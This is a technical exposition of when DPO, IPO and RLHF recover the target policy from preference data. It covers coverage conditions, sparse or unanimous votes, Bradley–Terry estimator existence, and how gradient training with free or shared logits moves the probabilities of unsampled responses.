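Proposition 4.2, the counterpart for IPO, assumes that the policy minimises IPO's population loss exactly. With π_ref = (1/2, 1/2, 0), this fixes π(1)/π(2) at exp((p − 1/2)/β), where p is the probability that raters prefer response 1 to response 2. (The published proof has exp(p/β), an error that doesn't affect the argument.) Any policy with this ratio is a minimiser, even if it gives response 3 some probability, in which case J is minus infinity.

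Song and colleagues therefore call global coverage necessary for DPO and IPO, but their propositions prove only that a disastrous policy exists among those that fit the data. Gradient descent may well end up at a different one. The propositions also depend on reference probabilities of exactly zero.

### The guarantee with global coverage

Global coverage is also sufficient. Theorem 4.1 states that, under the same assumption about the implicit rewards,

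J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ a constant × C_glo·√ε.

The proof shows where the coverage coefficient comes from. Let e(y) be the difference between the true reward of y and its implicit reward under π. Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, and from this it follows that

J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ the average of e(y) − e(y′) over y ∼ π\* and y′ ∼ π.

So the result depends on how accurate the implicit rewards are on responses from π\* and π, but the assumption only covers responses from π_ref. Global coverage ensures that no response is more than C_glo times as likely under π\* or π as under π_ref, so switching distributions multiplies the mean squared error by at most C_glo², and its square root by at most C_glo. The constant in the implicit rewards cancels in e(y) − e(y′), so the proof also works when only reward differences are accurate, which is what DPO's loss provides.

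This bound has to cover any response π might produce. DPO's loss doesn't restrict which responses those are, because it penalises deviation from the reference policy only on responses in the data. The theorem therefore needs a condition on all policies, not only on π\*.

### Why reinforcement learning needs less

RLHF fits a reward model to the same comparisons, so it has no more information about an unsampled response than DPO does. In the running example, the comparisons fix r(1) − r(2) = ln 2 but don't constrain r(3). A real reward model will still give response 3 some score, but that score may be badly wrong. Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with reward over-optimisation. A reward model trained on responses from the starting policy agrees with the true reward at first, but its scores diverge from the true reward as training moves the policy towards responses less like those the reward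 model was trained on.

Song and colleagues accept that RLHF would also fail in a version of their counterexample. If the learned reward of response 3 went to infinity, the trained policy would put all its probability on that response. They exclude this case by assuming that the learned reward r̂ always lies between −R′ and R′, which is realistic because practitioners routinely clip or normalise rewards during reinforcement learning. The equivalent assumption for DPO would bound β·log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) for every possible response, but nothing in DPO's training enforces such a bound.

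A bounded reward is enough to keep the policy near the reference policy. If reinforcement learning optimises perfectly, the resulting policy is π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β)/Ẑ, where Ẑ is the average of exp(r̂(y)/β) over y ∼ π_ref. Its divergence from the reference policy is then

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = (average of r̂(y)/β over y ∼ π) − log Ẑ.

The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so log Ẑ is at least the average of r̂(y)/β over y ∼ π_ref. The divergence is therefore at most the difference between two averages of r̂/β. Since r̂ can't vary by more than 2R′,

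KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

The policy thus stays inside a KL ball of known size, and the local condition can replace the global one. Theorem 4.2 gives the bound

J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ a constant × C_KL·√ε,

where ε is now the reward model's mean squared error on responses from π_ref, and C_KL is the coefficient for ε_KL = 2R′/β.

RLHF's advantage therefore comes from combining a bounded learned reward with a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples. The bound limits how much the policy can gain by moving to an unfamiliar response, and the penalty discourages the move. When π_ref(3) = 0, the policy in the counterexample would incur an infinite penalty as soon as it produced response 3. DPO's loss doesn't include this penalty, though Song and colleagues add one in a modified method called HyPO.

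To see how far this protection goes in the running example, suppose that learned rewards must lie between −ln 3 and ln 3, and that the reward model has learned the reward difference between responses 1 and 2 perfectly. Perfect reinforcement learning then gives response 3 a probability between 0.07 and 0.75, depending on the score the reward model happens to give it. If the true reward of response 3 is ln 3, J lies between 0.25 and the optimal 0.69 under RLHF, but can be as low as 0 for DPO's minimisers. If the true reward is −ln 3, J can fall to −1.09 under RLHF and almost to −2.20 under DPO.

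RLHF limits the damage in both cases, but it finds the true optimum only if the reward model happens to be accurate on the response that μ never produces. Theorem 4.2 doesn't apply here because it requires the reward model to be accurate on responses from π_ref, and π_ref does produce that response.

Even where the theorem applies, its bound may be loose. If a policy perfectly optimises a bounded reward, π(y)/π_ref(y) is at most exp(2R′/β), which is about 485 million when R′ = 1 and β = 0.1. The coefficient C_KL can be even larger, because it has to hold for every policy in the KL ball.

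### Softmax models never give a response zero probability

One might object that none of this can happen with a real language model, because its softmax function gives every token, and therefore every response, a probability above zero. If the compared responses are sampled from such a model, μ and π_ref have the same support, C_glo is finite and the target policy is the only minimiser of the population loss.

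The objection is correct about exact zeros as long as the samples come from the full distribution. Common settings such as top-k sampling, which allows only the k most probable tokens at each step, give some responses zero probability again. Data from people or other models is not guaranteed to have the right support either.

Even if no response has probability exactly zero, the guarantee is extremely weak. An ordinary response of 100 tokens, each with probability 1/2, has a total probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. C_glo is then at least 10³⁰, so √ε would have to be below about 10⁻³⁰ for the bound in Theorem 4.1 to be informative. The squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so reaching that level would take about 10⁶⁰ comparisons.

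The running example shows that something can go wrong, which a loose upper bound alone doesn't prove. Suppose that one comparison in 1,000 is between responses 1 and 3, another one in 1,000 is between 2 and 3, and the rest are between 1 and 2. The comparison graph is now connected, and the target policy (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) is the only minimiser. But moving from there to (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) raises the average cross-entropy only from 0.6365 to 0.6380, while J falls from 0.69 to 0.13. Training that stops when the cross-entropy is within a quarter of a percent of its minimum could therefore end at either policy.

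Song and colleagues construct an extreme case in their appendix. One response has a reference probability of 1/n⁴ and an implicit reward that is too high by n, while all other implicit rewards are correct. The mean squared error is n²/n⁴ = 1/n², which goes to zero as n grows. They use this case to show that the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), can become arbitrarily large.

The effect on J is just as bad. Suppose n = 20 and β = 1, and all responses are equally good, so the target policy is the reference policy. The mean squared error is only 0.0025, and the reference policy produces the overrated response on average once in 160,000 samples. But the trained policy produces it 99.97% of the time, and its J is about 12 below the optimum.

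Song and colleagues say the belief that DPO and RLHF are equivalent depends on assuming that the implicit reward is correct for every response. That is a much stronger condition than supervised learning can meet, since it can at best make the reward accurate on average over the training distribution. An error on a rare enough response hardly affects that average, even if the response's probability is above zero.

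### Is it enough to cover the target policy?

Global coverage requires data on every response, including ones that no sensible policy would give. A weaker requirement is that the data cover the target policy, so that π\*(y)/μ(y) is never too large. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that an algorithm can compete with a target policy whenever the data cover that policy. Song and colleagues note that the algorithm relies on explicit pessimism, which means assuming the worst about responses that the data barely cover, and that it takes too much computation to run on language models. They conjecture that ordinary RLHF can't succeed under this condition, because a small KL divergence still allows very large probability ratios between the policy and the reference policy.

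Xiong and colleagues' condition for DPO also involves only π\*, despite the claim that DPO needs global coverage, because they make two other assumptions. They consider only policies with the same support as π\*, which excludes policies that give probability to impossible responses, and they assume that the policy minimises the loss exactly. Under these assumptions the coefficient only has to be finite, whether it is 3 or 10³⁰, but its size matters when the fit is only approximate.

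In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) prove a result for approximate fits under DPO, IPO and several related methods. The result still requires coverage of only the target policy. For DPO with Bradley–Terry preferences, their benchmark is the usual target policy π\*.

Their coverage condition concerns errors instead of probabilities. For a policy π, let d(y) be log π(y) − log π\*(y), shifted by a constant so that its average over μ is zero. The condition is that, for some number C and every policy that the model can represent,

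(average of d(y)² over y ∼ π\*) ≤ C × (average of d(y)² over y ∼ μ).

In other words, a policy that is nearly right on the sampled responses must also be nearly right on the responses that π\* would give. No such C exists in the running example when response 3 is never sampled. For the policy (0.02, 0.01, 0.97), d is zero on both sampled responses, so the right-hand side is zero, but the left-hand side is about 6.

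Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if the condition holds, KL(π\* ‖ π) has an upper bound that shrinks to zero as the policy's population loss approaches its minimum. The bound is tighter when C is small and when the loss function is strongly curved around its minimum. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, whereas DPO's logistic loss flattens out for large reward differences, so DPO's guarantee is weaker. The squared loss also worked better in their small summarisation experiment.

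Agarwal and colleagues can rely on this weaker kind of coverage partly because they bound a different quantity. The shortfall in J is β·KL(π ‖ π\*), which averages over responses from the trained policy π. They bound KL(π\* ‖ π), which averages over responses from the target policy π\*, so it increases only slightly if π gives some probability to responses that π\* avoids.

The policy (0.660, 0.330, 0.010) from the proof of Proposition 4.1 is only 0.01 away from the target policy (2/3, 1/3, 0) in KL(π\* ‖ π), yet its J is minus infinity. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because Agarwal and colleagues assume that all log-probabilities are bounded, but a reference probability very close to zero gives a similar contrast.

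Conversely, a policy can have an infinite KL(π\* ‖ π) and still score close to the optimum. In the running example, the target policy π\* is (1/3, 1/6, 1/2). The policy (2/3, 1/3, 0) is infinitely far from it because it never gives response 3, yet its J is only 0.69 below the optimum. A bound on KL(π\* ‖ π) guarantees that the policy still gives the good responses, but doesn't prevent it from also giving a bad one.

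A limit on π\*(y)/μ(y) is sufficient, but their condition can also hold when some responses are never sampled, because a model with shared parameters can't set every probability independently. Song and colleagues describe a small model of this kind, in which three responses have the features (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1), and each response's logit is a weighted sum of its two features. The logits are therefore always evenly spaced. With a uniform reference policy, comparing the first two responses then determines the probability of the third, so the loss has only one minimiser. That minimiser is the target policy if and only if the true rewards are also evenly spaced. In the running example they aren't, because responses 1 and 2 have rewards ln 2 and 0, so even spacing would give response 3 a reward of −ln 2, but its true reward is ln 3.

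## What does a finite dataset add to the problem?

A finite dataset can leave the target policy undetermined even if μ can produce every response. It omits some responses and most prompts, and a few votes on a pair give only a rough estimate of the true preference probability.

### Responses that never turned up

Take a set of responses with total probability p under μ, such as all the answers to a question that recommend seeing a doctor. One draw misses the set with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n:

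| Responses drawn for the prompt | Chance of missing a set with p = 0.1 | Chance of missing a set with p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 4 | 66% | 96% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 74% |
| 300 | almost 0 | 5% |

The dialogue data in the original DPO paper contain one preference pair, or two draws from μ, for each of 170,000 conversations. For any given conversation, a set of responses with a total probability of 10% under μ therefore has an 81% chance of being missed entirely. Drawing four responses instead of two lowers that chance only to 66%.

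In the running example with a uniform μ, a single pair misses response 3 with probability 4/9. Five pairs fail to link all three responses about 15% of the time, partly because a third of pairs, on average, contain the same response twice.

Linking K responses takes at least K − 1 pairs, so one pair is enough only for a prompt with two possible responses, and realistic prompts have more. With one pair per prompt, the conditions for a unique minimiser almost never hold for an individual prompt. Whether training still ends near π\* depends on how the model generalises from the responses in the data to all the others.

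### Prompts that never turned up

The same formula applies to prompts. If a kind of prompt makes up a fraction q of what users ask, a dataset of N independently drawn prompts contains none of that kind with probability (1 − q)^N. For 170,000 prompts, that probability is 18% for a kind that occurs once in 100,000 prompts and 84% for one that occurs once in a million.

A missing prompt leaves more undetermined than a missing response. A pair of responses to a prompt fixes the ratio of their probabilities, but the loss has no term for a prompt outside the data. If the model could set its probabilities separately for every prompt, its behaviour on the missing prompt would not affect the loss.

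With a fixed budget, covering more prompts means covering fewer responses to each. Suppose a developer can pay for 170,000 comparisons and collects 15 for each prompt instead of one. The chance of missing a kind of response that makes up a tenth of the responses to a prompt falls from 81% to 4%. But the data then contain about 11,000 prompts instead of 170,000, and the chance of missing a kind of prompt that occurs once in 10,000 rises from almost zero to 32%.

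### Unanimous votes

Even for a pair that is in the data, the votes may be misleading. Azar and colleagues describe a pair where raters prefer one response with probability 0.8, but the few votes collected all go the same way. At that probability, three votes are unanimous 52% of the time and ten votes 11% of the time. With a single vote, the observed preference is always 0 or 1.

Practical datasets often have one annotation, or at most a few, for each prompt and pair of responses, according to *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024). Most pairs then look as if every rater would agree.

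Let h be the log-ratio of the winner minus that of the loser. The DPO loss for a unanimous pair is

−log σ(βh) = log( 1 + exp(−βh) ).

This loss falls towards zero as h grows but never reaches it, so no finite h minimises the loss. With a true preference of 0.8, the target policy has h = ln 4/β ≈ 1.39/β, but training keeps increasing h past this value.

Changing β doesn't help, because the loss depends only on the product βh. The loss reaches 0.01 at h = 4.6 when β = 1, and at h = 46 when β = 0.1. If each response has its own logit, gradient descent eventually makes h grow roughly as log(t)/β, where t is the number of steps. Fisch and colleagues conclude that β can limit how fast training approaches the degenerate policy but can't change where it ends up. In practice, training stops after a limited number of steps, so the final h depends on both β and the number of steps.

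IPO's loss for the same vote has its minimum at h = 1/(2β). With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, this makes the winner 1.65 times as likely as the loser. If these two responses are the only ones compared, the population loss has its minimum at h = (0.8 − 0.5)/β, which makes the winner 1.35 times as likely. A single vote therefore also moves IPO's solution too far, but only by a limited amount. On average, h equals the population value of 0.3, since it is 0.5 after 80% of votes and −0.5 after the other 20%. The limit is useful only if β is not too small, because at β = 0.01 IPO makes the winner e^50 times as likely as the loser.

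Fisch and colleagues prove that when votes are unanimous, no response appears in more than one pair, and every response has its own parameter, DPO sends h to infinity for every pair, whatever β is. Their corollary shows that every policy that minimises the loss in this limit puts all its probability on responses that never lost a comparison, but each winner only needs a probability above zero. Responses outside the data never lost either, so they can receive almost all of the probability.

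In the running example, suppose the data consist of a single vote for response 1 over response 2. The target policy (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) has a loss of 0.405. A policy that gives response 1 probability 0.001, response 2 probability 0.000001 and response 3 the rest has a loss of 0.001, but its J is about 0.01, far below the optimal 0.69. Minimising the loss with exact preferences at least gives the right ratio between responses 1 and 2, but minimising it with one vote does not.

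A formula in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* leads to the same conclusion. If winners and losers are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, the DPO minimiser is proportional to

π_ref(y)·( π_w(y)/π_l(y) )^(1/β).

For a prompt with one pair, the ratio in brackets is 1/0 for the winner, 0/1 for the loser and 0/0 for every other response. The formula therefore gives the winner infinite weight and the loser zero weight, and leaves the weight undefined for almost all possible responses.

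A reward model trained on the same votes has the same problem in principle, because its best-fitting rewards are infinite too. Azar and colleagues suggest that the problem is milder for RLHF in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. As with clipped rewards, this keeps the policy near the reference policy.

Collecting more votes on the same pair solves the problem only if raters sometimes disagree. If the labels are copied from a ranking, or from a scoring model that always gives the same answer for a given pair, they will be unanimous no matter how many are collected.

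### When DPO's sampled loss has a finite minimiser

For one prompt, with a separate logit for each response, minimising DPO's sampled loss is the same as fitting the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood. This has a finite solution if and only if, however we divide the responses into two groups, some response in each group has beaten a response in the other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* credits this condition to Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957).

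*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates the condition in terms of a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every vote. A unique finite solution exists, up to the usual constant, if and only if every response can be reached from every other by following the arrows.

This is much stricter than requiring a connected comparison graph, for which K − 1 pairs are enough. With one vote per pair, at least K pairs are needed, and exactly K are enough only if the votes form a cycle. For three responses with one vote on each pair, DPO has a finite minimiser only if the votes contradict each other, for example 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, and if they are consistent, the solution diverges to infinity.

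In the running example, the chance that DPO has no finite minimiser falls quickly as votes accumulate:

| Votes on each of the three pairs | Chance of no finite minimiser |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

But five votes per pair already means 15 votes for a single prompt with only three possible responses. Pairs that raters nearly always decide the same way also help much less. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* gives a sufficient condition for any comparison graph, in which each pair counts in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that raters prefer one response to the other. A pair that raters decide 99 to 1 counts about 1/25 as much as an evenly matched one.

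IPO doesn't need Ford's condition, because its quadratic loss has a finite minimiser for any set of votes.

A real model shares its parameters across prompts, so a vote on one prompt can counteract a vote on a similar one. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* links Ford's condition to separation in logistic regression, which extends the idea to shared parameters. If the log-ratios are linear in the parameters, DPO has no finite minimiser when moving the parameters in some direction raises the preferred response's log-ratio relative to the rejected one's for at least one vote and lowers it for none. Conflicting votes on similar prompts can rule out such a direction, but a model with billions of parameters and far fewer votes can usually fit them all.

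### Azar and colleagues' experiments

Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on three responses, a, b and c, with one vote on each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. The policy had one free logit per response. They trained it for 18,000 steps with Adam and repeated each run with 10 random seeds. With DPO, the policy converged to always giving a for every β they tried. With IPO, it stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

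Both results follow from the theory. Response a never loses, so Ford's condition fails and DPO has no finite minimiser. IPO's target is for every winner to lead by 1/(2β), which is impossible for all three pairs at once. The least-squares compromise puts a ahead of b by 1/(3β), and b ahead of c by the same amount. With a uniform reference policy, this gives a, b and c probabilities of about (0.45, 0.32, 0.23) respectively at β = 1 and (0.96, 0.03, 0.001) at β = 0.1. The experiment confirms the algebra but is weak evidence about language models, whose parameters are shared and whose training is much shorter relative to the number of responses.

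Azar and colleagues ran a second experiment to show that DPO removes any response that never wins. The argument is sound for a response that appears only as a loser, and they expect such responses to be common in real data, where most responses appear rarely or only once. But the printed dataset can't produce the reported curves. It contains one vote for a over b and one for b over a, so the reference policy already minimises both losses. The dataset is probably a misprint, and the result shouldn't count as evidence.

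The last experiment by Azar and colleagues used four responses with partly cyclic preferences. Raters preferred the fourth response to each of the others with probability 0.75. The first beat the second with probability 0.99 but lost to each of the other two with probability 0.75. At β = 0.1, IPO ranked the fourth response highest, while DPO ranked the first highest. The first response's 99% win rate over the second, which Azar and colleagues give as the reason, does not fully explain DPO's ranking. With exact preferences and equally frequent pairs, DPO's minimiser ranks responses by their average win rate, which is 0.75 for the fourth response and about 0.50 for the first. DPO would then also have ranked the fourth highest, so the difference must depend on how the experiment sampled its pairs or votes.

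### How quickly the sampled minimiser converges

If the set of possible responses to a prompt is fixed, the comparison graph is connected, and every edge keeps gaining votes, the sampled loss approaches the population loss. If preferences also follow Bradley–Terry with finite rewards and the target policy is realisable, Ford's condition eventually holds and DPO's sampled minimiser converges to π\*. If the population loss has many minimisers, the sampled minimiser approaches the set of them but need not converge to any one of them.

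For a single pair with n votes, the standard error of the estimated reward difference is about

1/√( n·p(1 − p) ).

For responses 1 and 2 in the running example, this is 0.21 after 100 votes and 0.021 after 10,000. The shortfall in J shrinks faster. When the errors in the implicit rewards are small compared with β, the shortfall is approximately their variance under π\* divided by 2β. Four times as many votes therefore halve the errors and cut the shortfall to a quarter. The same errors produce a shortfall ten times as large at β = 0.1 as at β = 1.

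*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* proves that the total squared error across a comparison graph with d responses and n votes is at most of order d/n, multiplied by a factor that depends on the graph and on how evenly matched the compared responses are. This factor can be large, growing roughly as d³/W² if raters compare only responses within W places of each other in quality. Halving W then requires about four times as many votes for the same bound, although closer matches make each vote more informative, which offsets part of the increase.

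IPO's error also shrinks as 1/√n. For one pair, the error is √( p(1 − p)/n )/β. As n grows, IPO's estimate converges to its target only if the pairs are independent.

These rates are not very informative about a language model when each prompt is treated separately, because d is vastly larger than n. Sharing parameters reduces the number of quantities to estimate, but it can leave the model unable to represent the target policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows that DPO's population minimiser then depends on how often each pair occurs, so even unlimited data can lead to the wrong policy.

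### A guarantee for new prompts with noisy votes

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a guarantee that extends to prompts outside the data. It covers DPO, IPO and related losses, but in a simple setting where every comparison is between the same two one-token responses. The model turns each prompt into a vector, and the vectors form two clusters. One response is correct for the first cluster and the other for the second. Each recorded label is wrong with probability ε.

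The guarantee limits how often the trained model ranks the two responses in the wrong order on a new prompt. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, this error rate is exponentially small in the length of the vectors, provided ε is below 1/2 by a margin of order √(log N/N) for N training examples. When the clusters are more spread out, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)². By that formula, training needs 4 times as many examples as with clean labels when 25% of labels are wrong, and 25 times as many when 40% are wrong. A 25% rate of wrong labels is realistic, since Im and Li cite estimates that over 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular preference dataset, are noise.

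They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on yes-or-no style questions about AI behaviour, flipping a growing share of the labels. Accuracy fell less on a behaviour where the model's internal vectors for the two kinds of prompt were far apart than on one where they were close together. This fits the theorem, though the task is again a choice between two fixed answers.

The guarantee thus covers unsampled prompts and wrong labels, but not unsampled responses, because both possible responses appear in every comparison. It also does not describe the minimiser of the loss. It applies only to a limited number of training steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, which is too few steps for DPO to diverge.

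It also concerns only which response ranks higher, whereas J depends on the exact probabilities. In the running example, a third of raters prefer response 2 to response 1. Their votes count as mistakes under the mislabelling model, but under Bradley–Terry they are evidence that the reward difference is ln 2 and not larger.

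## Which of the equally good policies does training reach?

Training starts at the reference policy and follows the gradient, so which of the loss-minimising policies it reaches depends on that starting point and on how the model's parameters link one response to another. The simplest model has no such links.

### One free logit per response

Give each response its own logit θ(y), as in the uniqueness proof for IPO. If raters only compare responses 1 and 2, DPO's population loss depends on the logits only through θ(1) − θ(2). As before, p is the true probability that raters prefer response 1, and q is the policy's prediction of it. A gradient step of size η adds

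ηβ(p − q) to θ(1), −ηβ(p − q) to θ(2), and 0 to θ(3).

The logit of the unsampled response never moves. Response 2 loses exactly what response 1 gains, so θ(1) + θ(2) keeps its starting value.

This is enough to find the endpoint. In the running example (rewards ln 2, 0 and ln 3, uniform reference policy, β = 1), all three logits start at 0 and training stops when θ(1) − θ(2) = ln 2. The logits are then 0.347, −0.347 and 0, which gives a policy of about (0.45, 0.23, 0.32) instead of the target (1/3, 1/6, 1/2). J rises from 0.597 to 0.627, less than a third of the way to the optimum of 0.693.

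The policy (0.45, 0.23, 0.32) would be optimal if response 3 had a reward of 0.347, the average of the rewards of responses 1 and 2. Similarly, for larger sets of responses, if the comparisons link all the sampled responses, gradient descent on free logits treats every unsampled response as if its reward were the unweighted average of the sampled responses' rewards. That may be a sensible default when the sampled responses are typical of the rest, but it uses no information about the unsampled response.

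IPO's loss also depends only on differences between logits, so the same argument applies. Training ends at about (0.36, 0.31, 0.33), while IPO's target is about (0.34, 0.29, 0.37).

With a single recorded vote for response 1, DPO has no finite minimiser, and gradient descent on free logits moves the policy towards (1, 0, 0). Some policies that almost always give response 3 also reach a loss near zero, but gradient descent doesn't approach them.

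### Why an unsampled response's probability still moves

A fixed logit doesn't mean a fixed probability, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the preferred response starts with probability 0.1, the rejected one with 0.8 and an unsampled one with 0.1. After training has raised the preferred logit by δ and lowered the rejected one by δ, the unsampled response has probability

0.1 / ( 0.1·exp(δ) + 0.8·exp(−δ) + 0.1 ).

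| δ | Preferred | Rejected | Unsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 1.04 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 2.08 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The unsampled response gains probability as long as the rejected response is more probable than the preferred one, and loses it afterwards. The gain can be much larger if the preferred response is rare. For example, the preferred response might start at a probability of one in a million, the rejected response at 0.9, and all unsampled responses together at 0.1. By the time the preferred response catches up with the rejected one, the unsampled responses have a total probability of 0.98, so training that stops there has mostly promoted responses that no rater saw.

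Kim and colleagues have a theorem about single gradient steps that seems to rule this out. Under this theorem, a response's probability rises if raters prefer it to its opponents more often than the current policy predicts, and falls if they prefer it less often. Its probability stays the same if the two rates are equal or if the response is never sampled. They make the same claim for recorded votes in a companion theorem.

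The proof assumes that each response's implicit reward can change independently of the others. Logits can, but implicit rewards are computed from probabilities, which can't. The theorem therefore holds for free logits, where it describes a DPO step well, but the table shows that it is wrong about probabilities. Even a sampled response can lose probability while its logit rises, if the logit of a more common response rises faster. *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which shares two authors with the paper by Kim and colleagues, repeats the claim that an unsampled high-reward response keeps the same probability.

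The free-logit model also helps assess a well-known counterexample from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), which compares DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm widely used for RLHF. In the counterexample, the reference policy never produces the last of three responses. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) still minimises DPO's loss, whereas PPO ends at (1, 0, 0) because its KL penalty excludes the last response.

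Gradient descent on free logits would never reach (0.1, 0, 0.9) from that reference policy. A probability of zero corresponds to a logit of minus infinity, and the logit of an unsampled response doesn't move. If the last response started with a tiny positive probability instead of zero, and the other two were equally likely, training could only make the last one rarer. The example proves that the loss permits a policy that favours an out-of-distribution response, but not that training reaches one.

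### What shared parameters change

DPO would be almost useless for a real language model if each response had its own free logit. Any particular long response is so improbable that a user wouldn't notice if it became a thousand times more or less likely. DPO does change how models behave, so nearly all of its effect must come from parameters that responses share.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, developed a way to trace this effect step by step. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, restates their result for the choice of a single token. For a small step of size η,

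change in log π ≈ −η·A·K·G.

Here G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. K measures how much a parameter update that changes one logit also changes the others, including logits for other prompts. A subtracts the probability-weighted average change so that the probabilities still add up to 1. If each response has its own free logit, K is the identity matrix. Kim and colleagues' theorem leaves out A and every entry of K that links different responses.

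K can move an unsampled response in the right or wrong direction. Song and colleagues illustrate the favourable case with the small model in which three responses have evenly spaced logits. Only responses 1 and 2 appear in the data, and they claim that DPO lowers both and raises response 3, the best one.

The printed example reverses its reward weights. With weights of [10, 1], the rewards are 10, 5.5 and 1, so the unsampled response is the worst and DPO correctly lowers its probability. The claim needs weights of [1, 10], which give rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. With β = 1, DPO then moves the uniform reference policy to about (0.0001, 0.011, 0.989). Both sampled responses correctly become rarer because the unsampled one is much better.

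In the running example, the same model makes matters worse, because even spacing wrongly ranks response 3 last. If its reward were −ln 10 instead of ln 3, the same assumption would help:

| Policy | Probabilities | J if r(3) = ln 3 | J if r(3) = −ln 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.60 | −0.54 |
| DPO with free logits | (0.45, 0.23, 0.32) | 0.63 | −0.46 |
| DPO with evenly spaced logits | (0.57, 0.29, 0.14) | 0.41 | −0.08 |
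| Best possible J | | 0.69 | 0.03 |

When responses share parameters, training implies a definite prediction about the unsampled response, rather than the neutral one implied by free logits. This prediction helps if the features that link responses also predict their rewards. Otherwise, training can produce a policy worse than the reference policy, even though it fits every comparison perfectly.

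### Song and colleagues' simulations

Song and colleagues tested both situations on a larger scale. In one simulation, each of 100 responses had 16 features, and the true reward was a weighted sum of those features. The 10,000 comparisons involved only the first 50 responses, and the best response was not among them. DPO raised the probability of the best response while the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell. Reinforcement learning with a learned reward model did the same.

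Correct extrapolation is possible in this set-up because the 50 sampled responses span all 16 feature dimensions, so accurate comparisons among them also determine the rewards of the other 50. The simulation shows that training can find this solution, but the features of a real language model may not predict reward this well.

The other simulation used 500 unrelated responses with random rewards between −10 and 10, and its comparisons covered only half of them. Over 5,000 training steps, the average probability of the unseen responses rose. Song and colleagues regard this as a failure to generalise, because these responses could be arbitrarily bad.

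The rise is puzzling because, when each response has its own softmax logit and training starts from a uniform policy, the probability of unseen responses can only fall. Training spreads out the sampled responses' logits while their sum stays fixed, which increases the sum of their exponentials and leaves less probability for the unseen responses.

A possible explanation is that the published formula for the policy divides each response's weight by the sum of all the weights, without an exponential. With this formula and small steps, training preserves the sum of the squared weights of the sampled responses. As these weights become more unequal, their sum shrinks, and the unseen responses gain probability.

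In the running example, starting from the same policy and using the same comparisons, the probability of response 3 falls from 0.333 to 0.320 with a softmax but rises to 0.345 with the printed formula. The simulation is therefore poor evidence that DPO generally favours unseen responses. The concern about merit is still justified, because both formulas multiply the probability of every unseen response by the same factor, whether it is good or bad.

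### Why both responses can become less likely

DPO's loss falls whenever the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses widens, even if both responses become less likely. With free logits and a single pair, training always makes the preferred response more likely. In real models, however, researchers have repeatedly seen both responses become less likely.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. They reproduced it by training a model with DPO on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. Each prompt was a question about whether the model agreed with a statement. The models are now old, but this minimal setting rules out several explanations, such as long responses or conflicts between training examples.

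| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of "sure", Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of "no", "yes", Yeah |

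The figures are averages over ten prompts. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when probability moves from "Yes" to "yes", which is harmless, and catastrophic when it moves from "No" to "Yes", which reverses the answer. They found similar results with IPO and with models that had no prior supervised fine-tuning.

Their explanation concerns the geometry of the model's last layer. The model represents the prompt as a vector h and each token z as a vector W_z, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. DPO widens the gap between preferred token y⁺ and rejected token y⁻ by moving h in the direction W_y⁺ − W_y⁻. This changes the logit of every token z in proportion to

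W_z · ( W_y⁺ − W_y⁻ ).

Suppose the token vectors have only one dimension, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves h in the negative direction. For each unit that h falls, the logit of "No" falls by one, the logit of "Never" falls by two and the logit of "Yes" rises by one. The loss improves because "Never" falls more than "No". Training also adjusts the token vectors, which raises the logit of "No" and lowers that of "Never", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

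For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES. They sum the model's internal vectors over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. Pairs with high scores, whose responses the model represents similarly, contributed most to displacement in two standard preference datasets.

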